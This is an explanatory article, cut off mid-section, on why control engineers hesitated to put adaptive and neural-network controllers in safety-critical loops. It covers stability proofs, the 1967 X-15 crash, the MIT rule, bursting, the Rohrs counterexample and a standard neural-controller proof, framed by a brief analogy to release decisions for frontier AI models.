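# Why control engineers kept learned models out of safety-critical loops, and what AI alignment can learn from it

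## Feedback loops, stability and learned models

Control engineering is the design of devices and software, such as thermostats and autopilots, that hold a physical system at a desired condition or steer it toward one. Most controllers follow formulas that a designer wrote and tuned. Others contain a learned model, meaning a model or controller that engineers fit to data. Neural networks are the best-known kind. Researchers have worked on self-adjusting controllers since the 1950s and on neural-network controllers since about 1990, yet few learned controllers run control loops whose failure could kill someone.

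Learned models attracted plenty of research interest but met resistance in deployment. A 1990 article on neural networks in control by Narendra and Parthasarathy gathered more than 5,000 citations in two decades, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021). The IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a leading annual meeting in the field, has run special sessions on learning since 2016. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 sessions and 182 papers from more than 100 institutions. However, in safety-critical uses such as airplane flight, the lack of stability guarantees has significantly hampered adoption, according to *A Survey on Machine Learning Applied to Dynamic Physical Systems* (2020).

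Uptake of self-adjusting controllers has been slow, but Annaswamy and Fradkov list examples on the JDAM guided bomb and the X-36 research aircraft, neither of which carries a crew, and on cement mills, paper machines and ships. Control engineers have been deciding whether to use such controllers for some seventy years. AI laboratories face a related decision each time they release a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available.

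### What a loop does to a model's errors

*Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) explains feedback with a car's cruise control. The car is the plant, the physical system under control. Its input is the throttle, its output is the speed, and the main disturbance is the slope of the road. An open-loop controller would choose a throttle setting in advance and keep it even when the slope changed. A closed-loop controller uses measurements of the plant to determine its next action. It measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose, and adjusts the throttle to correct the difference. A model here is a rule that predicts how the speed will respond to the throttle.

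Feedback can compensate for much that a controller's model leaves out. A controller that opens the throttle whenever the car is too slow can cope with a headwind or a full boot without measuring either. But feedback can also make a system unstable when the model is only modestly wrong, and simple arithmetic shows how.

Take a simplified car whose speed changes only through throttle corrections. Once a second the controller applies the correction that, by its model, would remove the whole speed error. Let b be the true effect of one unit of throttle and m the effect according to the model. The error e then changes from one step to the next by

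e(k+1) = (1 − b/m) · e(k)

With an exact model, m equals b and the error is gone after one step. If the model overstates the throttle's effect by a factor of two, the error halves at each step, which is slow but harmless. If the model puts the effect at only 40 per cent of its real value, the factor becomes −1.5. A car that is 2 km/h too slow ends up 3 km/h too fast, then 4.5 too slow, then 6.75 too fast, and the error keeps growing without limit. Somebody who checked the same model against recordings of a human driver would find only a steady underestimate, because the error grows only when the model is used in the feedback loop.

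A more fundamental problem is that the controller's actions change the data it receives next. Suppose engineers fitted the model to logs of gentle driving between 90 and 110 km/h. A few overcorrections take the car outside that range, where the model had no data and its predictions are likely to be at their worst. The controller then uses those predictions to choose the next throttle setting.

Good control creates a problem for a controller that keeps re-estimating its model as it runs. When the speed hardly varies, the measurements contain almost no information about how the car responds, and the estimates can drift. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the result, called bursting, using a plant much like the one above. Small disturbances push the estimates until the multiplying factor comes close to −1. The output then swings widely, which provides new information, and the estimates readjust.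 The drift can then start again. The remedy is persistent excitation, which means that the input signals vary enough to identify the unknown parameters. In a car, that would mean working the throttle up and down just to gather data, and in a closed loop nobody can guarantee that the condition will hold. Feldbaum had already put this conflict at the centre of the subject in 1960: a controller facing an uncertain plant has to probe it to learn and be cautious to stay stable, and too much of either interferes with the other.

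### Stability and how to prove it

An equilibrium is a condition that a system keeps if nothing disturbs it, such as the car running at its set speed. The equilibrium is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the system also eventually returns to it. For most realistic plants, nobody can solve the equations of motion exactly, so engineers need to establish stability some other way.

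The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It is a function V of the system's state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. The usual example is the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. Friction drains the energy whatever path the marble takes, so we know it must end at the bottom without computing the path.

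Let x be the speed error, and suppose the closed loop obeys dx/dt = −2x. Try V = x². By the chain rule,

dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = 2x · (−2x) = −4x²

which is negative for every x except zero. V therefore keeps shrinking, and the error shrinks with it. In this easy case one can check the answer against the exact solution, in which x decays as e^(−2t), but the proof never used it.

A term w can represent whatever the model got wrong, so that dx/dt = −2x + w and dV/dt = −4x² + 2xw. If w never exceeds 1 in size, V still falls whenever the speed error x is larger than one half in size, so the car settles into a band around the set speed. Schoellig and colleagues treat the errors of learned models this way, as a bounded disturbance, and the resulting property is called input-to-state stability. But if the model's error grows with the state, for example w = 3x, the loop obeys dx/dt = x and every deviation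 grows. A stability proof for a loop with a learned model therefore needs a bound on the model's error that holds over all the states the loop can reach, and establishing that bound is usually the hard part.

A stable system can still be unsafe, since it can hit something on its way back to equilibrium. Engineers therefore look for a set of safe states that the system, once inside, never leaves. Checking only that the present state breaks no rule is not enough, because a car ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h has not hit the wall but can no longer brake in time. Robotics, aerospace and vehicle engineering have traditionally framed safety in terms of such sets, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), and components such as vision systems and neural-network controllers are hard to verify formally in those terms.

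### The main kinds of controller

The simplest controllers have fixed gains, numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to an error. One set of gains rarely suits an aircraft in all flight conditions, because the same movement of a control surface does much more in fast, dense air than in slow, thin air. The classical solution is gain scheduling, in which the designer tunes a separate controller for each of a set of flight conditions and the system switches between them according to measured quantities such as altitude and Mach number. The gains change in flight, but they come from a table that engineers could inspect and test on the ground.

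Adaptive control drops the table and adjusts the controller's parameters automatically while it runs. The early version, which became known as the MIT rule, compares the plant's output with the output of an ideal reference and moves each parameter θ so as to reduce the difference e:

dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

where k sets the speed of adaptation. This is gradient descent, the same basic idea that trains neural networks today. It turned out that the rule could itself destabilise the loop, particularly when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement, and in the 1960s researchers began to derive adjustment rules from Lyapunov functions instead. What those rules deliver is easy to misread. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that an adaptive controller can track its target perfectly well while its parameters are still wrong.

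A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, and with enough units it can approximate a very wide range of functions. That makes it attractive where the physics of the plant is poorly known. Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh (2022), in *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems*, distinguish indirect designs, in which the network estimates the unknown part of the plant and a conventional formula computes the command, from direct designs, in which the network produces the command. Engineers can also train a network by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a numerical reward. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the model-free version, which works without a model of the plant, has no built-in closed-loop guarantees. Another standing complaint is that neural networks are opaque. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training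 of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, give this as the reason such controllers have limited use in aerospace, where a single mistake can be disastrous.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty at each point. Fitted to the cruise-control data, it would give a narrow range for the car's response at 100 km/h, where there are many measurements, and a wide one at 160 km/h, where there are none. The controller can then act more gently where the range is wide. The uncertainty depends on assumptions the engineer has to supply first, chiefly about the noise and how similar the function's values should be at nearby points.

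Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a sequence of actions, applies the first one, and plans again from the new measurement. A cruise controller of this type might calculate the best throttle sequence for the next ten seconds, subject to the speed limit and the distance to the car ahead, and repeat the calculation several times a second. The model can come from physics, data, or both, so MPC can use a learned model but doesn't require one. In either case, the operating limits are written explicitly into the planning problem.

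### Frozen networks and networks that keep learning

Arguments about learned controllers often conflate two different kinds of system. Engineers can train a network beforehand, freeze its weights and install it like any other software, or they can let the weights keep changing while the plant runs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes the two in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), calling the frozen kind "learned AI" and the kind that adapts in operation "learning AI".

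Urban Air Mobility News reported the FAA's view that if a network is frozen, its designer can do the safety work during design and validation. The objections concern whether that work can cover enough, since nobody can test every input and the plant may change. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider a network trained extensively on one version of a plant whose parameters then change without warning. They expect such a loop to be highly prone to bursting, and say that how to analyze it is an open problem. Aviation already has something close to a frozen learned component. The FAA's roadmap describes the newest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, as based on risk models produced by machine learning.

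A network that keeps learning in service raises a further objection, because the controller in use next month will not be the one that passed the tests. The FAA warns that such a network may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Continued learning also adds a second feedback path, in which the controller's behaviour affects the data it learns from, the data change its weights, and the weights change its behaviour. This path can be unstable even when the original loop is stable. Classical adaptive control raises the same objection, although it may adjust only a handful of parameters.

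### A short chronology

- 1958: Whitaker and colleagues publish the work behind the MIT rule. The demand comes from high-performance aircraft, which fly in too wide a range of conditions for one fixed setting.
- 1965–66: Shackcloth and Butchart, and then Parks, help to put adaptive control on a Lyapunov footing.
- 1967: An X-15 rocket aircraft with an adaptive controller breaks up in flight and its pilot dies.
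- 1982: Rohrs and colleagues show that even the Lyapunov-based rules can fail under disturbances or unmodelled dynamics, the behaviour of the real plant that the designer's model leaves out.
- 1990: Narendra and Parthasarathy set out the basic principles for neural networks in control.
- 1999–2009: NASA and Boeing run a programme of neural flight control on a modified F-15.
- 2016: The learning-based sessions begin at the Conference on Decision and Control.
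- 2024: The FAA releases its roadmap in August, by the dates in an FAA (2024) briefing.
- 2026: Schoellig and colleagues still place learning during operation, with closed-loop guarantees intact, among the tasks for future research.

### Four explanations for the slow uptake

People have offered four explanations for why so much research led to so little use in safety-critical loops. These can all be partly true, but they imply different patterns of adoption.

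Engineers may have been right to distrust these systems after seeing them fail. Emami and colleagues report that the NASA and Boeing programme left serious concerns about complex designs and unpredictable behaviour, particularly for crewed aircraft. If distrust is the main reason learned models were kept out, we would expect engineers to be wary even in plants that need no outside approval.

The obstacle may instead be certification, an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets the safety rules for its use. According to the FAA's roadmap, conventional methods in aviation assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and a system that learned its task does not fit that assumption. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* says that existing software practices also do not cover the data-driven side of machine learning. If certification is the obstacle,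 learned controllers should do noticeably better where no certificate is required.

Learning may simply offer too little over what engineers already have. A well-tuned fixed controller or a gain schedule may be good enough for most plants. Annaswamy and Fradkov suggest that adaptive methods spread more slowly than model predictive control (MPC) partly because they are worth using only when an application needs retuning in real time. If so, uptake should be low even where failure does little harm.

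The last explanation is a lack of money and expertise. Annaswamy and Fradkov also cite the complexity of implementation, which they expect to matter less as computing improves. Limited expertise also constrains regulators, and the FAA's roadmap includes a plan to train its own workforce in AI. If this explanation is right, large operators with specialist staff should adopt learned models first, and the others should follow as the tools become cheaper.

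## Early failures: the X-15 crash and the counterexamples to adaptive control

Distrust of self-adjusting controllers goes back to the fatal crash of the third X-15 rocket aircraft in 1967 and a handful of small mathematical examples. The crash is much better known, but the examples are better evidence because anyone can rerun them and see which step goes wrong.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15 from 1959 to 1968 to study piloted flight at very high speeds and altitudes. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet. It then climbed under rocket power, once reaching 354,200 feet, and glided back to land. Near the top of the climb there was almost no air for the control surfaces to push against, so the pilot turned the aircraft with small rockets. A few minutes later it was back in dense air at several times the speed of sound.

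The pilot selected the control gains on two of the three X-15s. The third, X-15-3, carried the MH-96, an adaptive system from Minneapolis-Honeywell. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. The pilot's stick movement went into a simple electronic model of the response the designers wanted, a smooth lag with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The system compared the model's rate of rotation with the aircraft's measured rate, multiplied the difference by a gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly.

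The higher the gain, the more closely the aircraft follows the model, until the loop starts to oscillate. The MH-96 worked at that edge on purpose. It raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the signal that drove the gain as

y = |G(s)·δ| − k

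where δ is the controller's output, G(s) is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would show up, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. A positive y lowered the gain and a negative y raised it.

This scheme needed no measurement of speed or air density, and the designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data beforehand. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry. The system's redundancy and adjustable gain also compensated for broken electronic components so well that pilots mostly didn't notice the failures. This made the system reliable, but it also meant adaptation could hide a fault.

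NASA also recorded two weaknesses over 65 flights. Pilot commands and stray signals could cut the gain at a bad moment. The gain could also settle above its critical value, where mechanical slack and saturated electronics let the aircraft's motion grow. High altitude made the second problem worse because, with almost no aerodynamic control available, no gain was high enough to produce the desired response. The gain therefore went to its maximum and was still there when the aircraft began to re-enter.

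### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight almost second by second. Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force separated from the B-52 at 10:30:07. A pod on the right wingtip held an experimental probe with its own electric motor. The probe had flown before at lower altitudes, and management had not required environmental tests because the probe did not count as flight-critical equipment. At about 90,000 feet, one minute after launch, the motor began to arc in the thin air. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

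Within about 20 seconds Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. He then switched his main attitude indicator to a precise-pointing mode required for one of the experiments. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre he exceeded the specified bank angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft. Ground controllers had been receiving erratic data since the arcing began, yet they kept telling him the flight was going well.

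By the time the aircraft reached its peak altitude, somewhat above 260,000 feet, its nose was about 15 degrees off course. At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the small rockets with his left hand. Barshi and colleagues think he responded to the attitude indicator as if it were in its normal mode. They also find that he forgot the required step of disengaging the MH-96. At 10:33:25 ground control told him he was in "real good shape". He reported a spin at 10:34:01.

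After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at 26 degrees per second, their maximum rate. A surface at its rate limit falls further behind its command as the command grows, and this delay helps keep the oscillation going. Adams could not pull out of the dive. The aircraft broke up at 10:34:54 under loads that Dydek and colleagues put at 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, and Adams died.

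The adaptive controller therefore played a late but decisive part in the accident. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing set off the accident and that the limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They also think that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the limit cycle, and that ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of malfunction. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss of control to electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that acted together, partly by influencing the pilot's decisions.

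### Could a modern controller have saved the aircraft?

Dydek and colleagues had given a more optimistic account in 2008. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, modelling the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, paused at around 15 degrees, departed from its path near peak altitude and went into a spin, with a limit cycle in the adaptive gains. The simulation did not reproduce the real flight's excessive wing-rocking or its recovery from the spin.

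Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with an adaptive controller that had a stability proof. It added adaptive corrections to a conventional controller tuned at ten points along the planned trajectory. It also accounted for the limits on control-surface movement and kept its parameters from growing far beyond a fixed bound. Given the same fault, the new controller completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that, with such controllers, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

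The simulation does not support a claim that strong. The new design explicitly assumes uncertainty in the form of reduced control effectiveness, which is the fault the simulation applied. NASA's reconstruction includes corrupted instruments, dampers that dropped out and a pilot working from a display in an unfamiliar mode, but no loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulation also replaced the pilot with an automatic outer loop that followed the planned path using correct measurements. The study does show that a controller with modern safeguards can handle a severe actuator fault that causes a model of the MH-96 to fail. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a later version, is more careful and presents the work as "how and what if" scenarios.

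Later NASA engineers took a different lesson from the crash. They found the limit cycle with describing-function analysis, a pencil-and-paper method that approximates how a nonlinear part, such as a rate-limited actuator, responds to a sine wave. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, thought that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed it. NASA still used adaptation in its Space Launch System rocket, but it added a deliberately simple adaptive element to a fixed-gain controller and kept a direct connection to the classical stability margins.

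The crash proves that an adaptive controller can turn a recoverable situation into a fatal one, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes it as the only fatal aerospace flight accident on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights. If every flight had carried the same risk whatever the controller, a single fatal accident would still have had about a one-in-three chance of happening on X-15-3. That aircraft also had different displays from the other two, so even a longer record would not have isolated the effect of the MH-96.

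Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board asked for a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo. The recommendations it reports did not single out the controller. The X-15 made eight more flights before the programme ended.

### The MIT rule and the size of the command

Some adaptive controllers fail even in mathematical examples, which have no pilot, wiring or weather. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) starts with the MIT rule, which adjusts a parameter by gradient descent on the tracking error. The rule often worked, but it also failed in conditions that looked almost the same.

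A plant with one unknown number is enough to show why. Control engineers write a plant as a transfer function, in which the symbol s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The plant 1/(s² + as + b) with an unknown gain kp in front therefore means

y″ + a·y′ + b·y = kp · u

The controller multiplies a constant command R by an adjustable number k, so that u = kR. The reference has the same dynamics as the plant but a known gain km, and its output settles at km·R/b. The plant's output matches the reference perfectly when k = km/kp, where kp is the plant's gain. The error e is the plant's output minus the reference's.

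By the MIT rule, k should move against the gradient of the error, which settles at kp·R/b. The designer doesn't know kp, so the rule uses km in its place. The constant 1/b can go into the adaptation speed g, which leaves

dk/dt = −g · km · R · e

Now differentiate the plant equation once and substitute this expression for dk/dt. The reference has settled, so the derivatives of y and e are the same:

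e‴ + a·e″ + b·e′ + g·km·kp·R²·e = 0

For an equation of this form with positive coefficients, the Routh–Hurwitz test says that the error dies away only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. The loop is therefore unstable when

g · km · kp · R² > a · b

If a = b = 1 and g·km·kp = 0.5, then at R = 1 the left side is 0.5 and the loop is stable. At R = 2 the left side is 2 and the loop is unstable. The error oscillates with a period of about five seconds and grows by a factor of roughly 2.5 each cycle.

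The plant and the controller are the same in both cases, and only the requested output has doubled. A linear controller with fixed gains cannot behave like this, because doubling its command doubles its response. An engineer who tested the adaptive loop thoroughly with commands of size 1 would have no warning of what happens at size 2. Faster adaptation also reduces the stability margin, because g appears on the same side as R².

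### Bursting and persistent excitation

A second kind of failure needs no change in the command at all. Anderson also reviews bursting, the cycle of slow drift and sudden oscillation, which can appear after a long period of apparently perfect control. It is easiest to follow in a plant that moves in steps:

y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + 0.1·u(k)

The controller is not given the two coefficients, so it keeps estimates of them, A and B. At each step it applies the input u = (1 − A·y)/B, which would bring the output to a target of 1 if the estimates were correct.

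Suppose the plant has settled at y = 1 and u = 1. Every measurement then gives the same equation, A + B = 1. The true pair (0.9, 0.1) satisfies it, and so do (0.93, 0.07) and (0.96, 0.04). All three pairs predict the next measurement perfectly, and a controller using any of them holds the output exactly at its target. Because every pair on the line A + B = 1 fits the data equally well, small amounts of noise push the estimates along it.

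The pairs do differ in how the controller responds to a disturbance. Substituting the control formula into the plant shows that each step multiplies an error by

0.9 − 0.1·A/B

This factor is 0 at the true values, so the error vanishes in one step. At (0.95, 0.05) it is −1. At (0.96, 0.04) it is −1.5, and any tiny disturbance sets off a growing oscillation. But the oscillation makes y and u vary, so the measurements again distinguish one pair of estimates from another. The estimates jump back towards their true values, the oscillation dies away, the signals become constant again and the drift resumes. An operator would see long quiet periods interrupted by occasional violent oscillations with no obvious external cause.

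What the quiet periods lack is persistent excitation. Put the signals that multiply the unknown parameters into a vector w, here w = (y, u). The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ w·wᵀ dτ ≥ α·I

with the integral running from t to t + T (or, for a plant that moves in steps, the corresponding sum). In words, within every window of length T, each possible error in the parameters must have a visible effect on the data. In the settled plant w stays at (1, 1). Raising A and lowering B by the same amount then has no effect at all, so the condition fails.

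The definition requires varied data in every window, so a burst during commissioning isn't enough if the controller keeps adapting for years afterwards.

### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980 the field had adjustment rules with Lyapunov-based stability proofs, and many researchers considered the central problem solved. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between its input and its output. Real plants always have a few extra fast lags, in actuators, sensors or flexible structures. Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed what could happen when the designer left these lags out. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) is the standard published version.

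Their plant was

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] · u

The designer knows only about the first factor. The second factor is the unmodelled dynamics, two well-damped lags about fifteen times faster than the first. It is almost exactly 1 for slow signals, so leaving it out looks reasonable. The reference model was 3/(s + 3). The controller computed u = ky·y + kr·r from the output y and the command r, starting from ky = −0.65 and kr = 1.14. If the plant had been 2/(s + 1), ky = −1 and kr = 1.5 would have matched the reference model exactly.

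Rohrs and colleagues ran the loop with different commands and with different disturbances added to the output:

| Command r | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable after a slow drift |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | unstable after a longer drift |

At 16.1 radians per second, the extra lags delay the loop's response by exactly half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign and reinforce the error they should cancel. A designer could avoid this by keeping fast signals out of the command, but nobody can choose the disturbances.

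The slow drift is harder to prevent because it can happen at any frequency. The adaptive law multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If the error contains a·sin(ωt + φ) and the signal contains c·sin(ωt), their product has a constant part, and its integral grows steadily:

½ · a · c · cos φ · t

A disturbance on the output appears in both the error and the measured signal, so the condition is easy to meet, and mains hum would be enough. The parameters then keep moving in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts. A smaller disturbance slows the drift but does not stop it. Halving the part that gets through makes the time to instability about four times as long.

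A calculation on their plant shows that the parameters can drift almost to instability while the output stays close to its target. With a constant command, the output settles exactly on target for any pair of settings with ky + kr = 0.5, including (−1, 1.5) and (−16, 16.5). With the parameters frozen, the Routh–Hurwitz test shows that the loop stays stable until ky falls below about −17.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in a 1983 preprint that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs" and were not a serious practical alternative to other methods. In the milder published version of 1985, which has the same title, they accept adaptive control where engineers can guarantee stability some other way, possibly by switching to a backup controller known to be stable or by adding other "safety nets".

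### The replies

Karl Johan Åström, one of the field's leading figures, wrote a commentary that the journal printed directly after the paper. He accepted the simulations but not the explanation. He thought the problem came from adjusting two parameters when the command contained enough information to determine only one. A constant command is persistently exciting of order one, meaning that it can determine a single parameter, while a sinusoid is of order two. If the command is a sinusoid of sufficiently low frequency and large amplitude, both parameters converge and the unmodelled dynamics cause no problems.

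An operator who wants a constant temperature won't supply a sinusoid, so Åström suggested that the controller should monitor the excitation and, when it is too low, either add small test signals or switch off the adaptation. Several practical systems already did something similar. Åström summed up the rule as "don't fit a model to bad data", and thanked Rohrs for challenging what the commentary called the adaptive establishment.

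Rohrs and colleagues had partly anticipated this answer. They agreed that enough excitation makes the ideal loop robust to some modelling error and disturbance, but warned that the amount it tolerates may be extremely small. They also pointed out that the fast sinusoid that destabilised their loop counts as sufficiently exciting by the usual measure. The actual requirement is much stricter than that measure, because the excitation has to be at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and strong enough to outweigh the disturbance.

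Anderson objects that the conclusion is too broad, describing the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. The conditions that Rohrs and colleagues attacked were sufficient for stability but not necessary, so when a plant violates them, the proof no longer applies but the loop may still be stable. In one of the five runs in the table, the command at 8 radians per second produced no instability even though the plant broke the assumption. Anderson adds that adaptive controllers were already working in real applications, which would be hard to explain if every such loop were unstable.

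Both replies refute the claim that no adaptive algorithm is usable, but they don't show that the algorithms were usable as published, since those did go unstable under small disturbances that any plant might meet. The working applications don't show this either, because engineers had usually added safeguards that the theory left out. Rohrs and colleagues themselves called for research into how the implemented systems differed from the theoretical ones.

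The argument did change the field. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers in the 1980s developed two broad remedies. One leaves the adaptive law unchanged and relies on persistently exciting commands. The other modifies the law, for example by pulling the parameters back when they grow too large, as in the redesigned X-15 controller. Later stability proofs, including those for neural controllers and L1 adaptive control, build on this work.

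### A model can suit one controller and mislead another

Anderson's next point is that a model's accuracy in a feedback loop depends on the controller as well as the model. This applies well beyond adaptive control, though engineers commonly speak of accuracy as a property of the model alone.

Compare two plants:

P₁ = 1/(s + 1)  and  P₂ = 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1))

The second plant, P₂, has an extra lag of a tenth of a second, such as a slow valve might add. If both plants receive the same step input without feedback, their outputs never differ by more than about 8 per cent of the final value. An engineer with slightly noisy data could easily take P₁ as a model of P₂.

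Now put each plant in a loop whose input is K times the difference between the target and the output. With K = 1 both loops rise smoothly to half the target, and the model remains a good guide. With K = 100 the model predicts a very fast, smooth rise to 99 per cent of the target. The real loop obeys

y″ + 11·y′ + 1010·y = 1000·r

At a gain of 100, its output overshoots its final value by about 58 per cent, then oscillates about five times a second before settling. The model, which was nearly perfect at a gain of 1, is useless here.

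Two systems that respond very differently on their own can also behave alike under feedback. Given a constant input, the output of 1/s rises forever while that of 1/(s + 1) levels off, but in a feedback loop with K = 100 the two behave almost identically. Predictive accuracy on recorded data can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it would be for designing a controller.

This is a particular problem for adaptive controllers, which usually fit a model and then design the best controller for it. The data come from the plant under the old controller. The new controller may be much more aggressive, and the data don't show whether the model still holds under it. Multiple-model adaptive control has the same problem. A supervisor keeps several candidate models, each with its own controller, and switches to the controller whose model currently fits best. The model that fits best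 under the current controller may be one whose own controller would destabilise the plant.

Switching off the learning would not remove the error in P₁, because the error does not come from adaptation. Engineers can trust even a frozen model only with controllers similar to those they tested it with.

### Anderson's remedies

Anderson recommends that an adaptive system change its controller in small steps and only when the change is safe. The model is reliable near the current controller, so a small step should give roughly the behaviour the model predicts. Data from the new loop then show whether the model needs correcting before the next step.

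With the two plants above, an engineer might first raise the gain from 1 to 10. The model still predicts no overshoot, but the real loop overshoots by about 14 per cent. This overshoot is uncomfortable but not dangerous, and it reveals the missing lag before anyone tries a gain of 100.

Small steps aren't enough if the goal is impossible. No gain can make the loop around P₂ settle as fast as the simple model predicts, because beyond a certain point more gain only adds oscillation. An algorithm that cannot detect this will keep raising the gain. Anderson therefore wants the system to report when the plant cannot meet the specified goal. The MH-96 had a similar problem at high altitude, where its gain rose to the maximum because the thin air made the target response impossible.

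Both remedies reduce performance. A cautious system adapts slowly, but engineers originally wanted adaptive flight control because conditions could change within seconds. A sudden actuator failure may leave no time for a series of small, tested steps, so the remedies suit a slowly ageing chemical plant better than a damaged aircraft.

Anderson concludes that the practitioners who distrusted adaptive control had good reason to. Several designs had looked sound, sometimes supported by proofs, but then became unstable for reasons that nobody saw at first. Anderson thinks engineers need remedies and an explanation of each failure before they can have confidence in the technology.

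## Stability proofs for neural controllers and what they assume

Control engineers took up neural networks just after spending a decade repairing their field's stability proofs. In 1990, Narendra and Parthasarathy showed in simulation that networks could identify and control nonlinear plants, but they did not prove the loops stable. Sanner and Slotine proved stability in 1992 for networks of Gaussian functions, with a conventional robust controller that took over if the state left the region the functions covered. Frank Lewis and co-workers then proved similar results for multilayer networks that control robot arms.

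Anthony Calise and Rolf Rysdyk brought the method to aircraft in *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks*, which describes a controller for the XV-15 tiltrotor. The XV-15 takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, and the throttle and stick swap roles between the two modes, which makes gain scheduling laborious. The design needs only a rough linear model at one operating point, and a neural network learns to cancel the difference between that model and the real aircraft.

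By then a new neural controller needed a stability proof to be taken seriously. Adaptive control had gained favour only after the stability results of 1980, according to Calise and Rysdyk, and the X-15 and the Rohrs counterexample had shown that adaptive controllers without adequate proofs could fail. Some early designs used one network as the entire controller and trained it by backpropagation. They sometimes performed well even in strong disturbances, but Emami and colleagues judge them unsafe for important missions, partly because nobody could analyse their stability. Designers also used the proof to work out how to adjust the weights.

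### The standard proof

Take a plant with one state x and an unknown function f:

dx/dt = f(x) + u

The controller should make x follow a smooth target xd. The network's output is Ŵᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is a list of fixed functions, such as Gaussian bumps, and Ŵ is the list of adjustable weights. Assume that on some bounded region of states there are ideal weights W for which

f(x) = Wᵀφ(x) + δ(x), with |δ(x)| ≤ ε

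Nobody has to know W, which only has to exist. Write e = x − xd for the tracking error and W̃ = W − Ŵ for the weight error. The control law is

u = dxd/dt − Ŵᵀφ(x) − k·e

It supplies the target's own rate of change, subtracts the network's estimate of f, and adds ordinary feedback with gain k. Putting it into the plant equation gives

de/dt = −k·e + W̃ᵀφ(x) + δ(x)

The weights follow the update law

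dŴ/dt = γ·e·φ(x)

where γ sets the speed of learning. As a Lyapunov function, take half the squared tracking error plus a term for the weight error:

V = e²/2 + W̃ᵀW̃/(2γ)

Because W is constant, W̃ changes at exactly the opposite rate to Ŵ. Differentiating V therefore gives

dV/dt = −k·e² + e·W̃ᵀφ + e·δ − e·W̃ᵀφ = −k·e² + e·δ

The terms that contain the unknown weight error cancel, and the designer chose the update law so that they would. Since δ is never larger than ε,

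dV/dt ≤ −|e|·(k·|e| − ε)

V falls whenever the tracking error exceeds ε/k. With ε = 0.1 and k = 2, this threshold is 0.05.

### Drift inside the band

Inside the band, V may rise and the weights can drift without limit, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the error ends up below 0.05.

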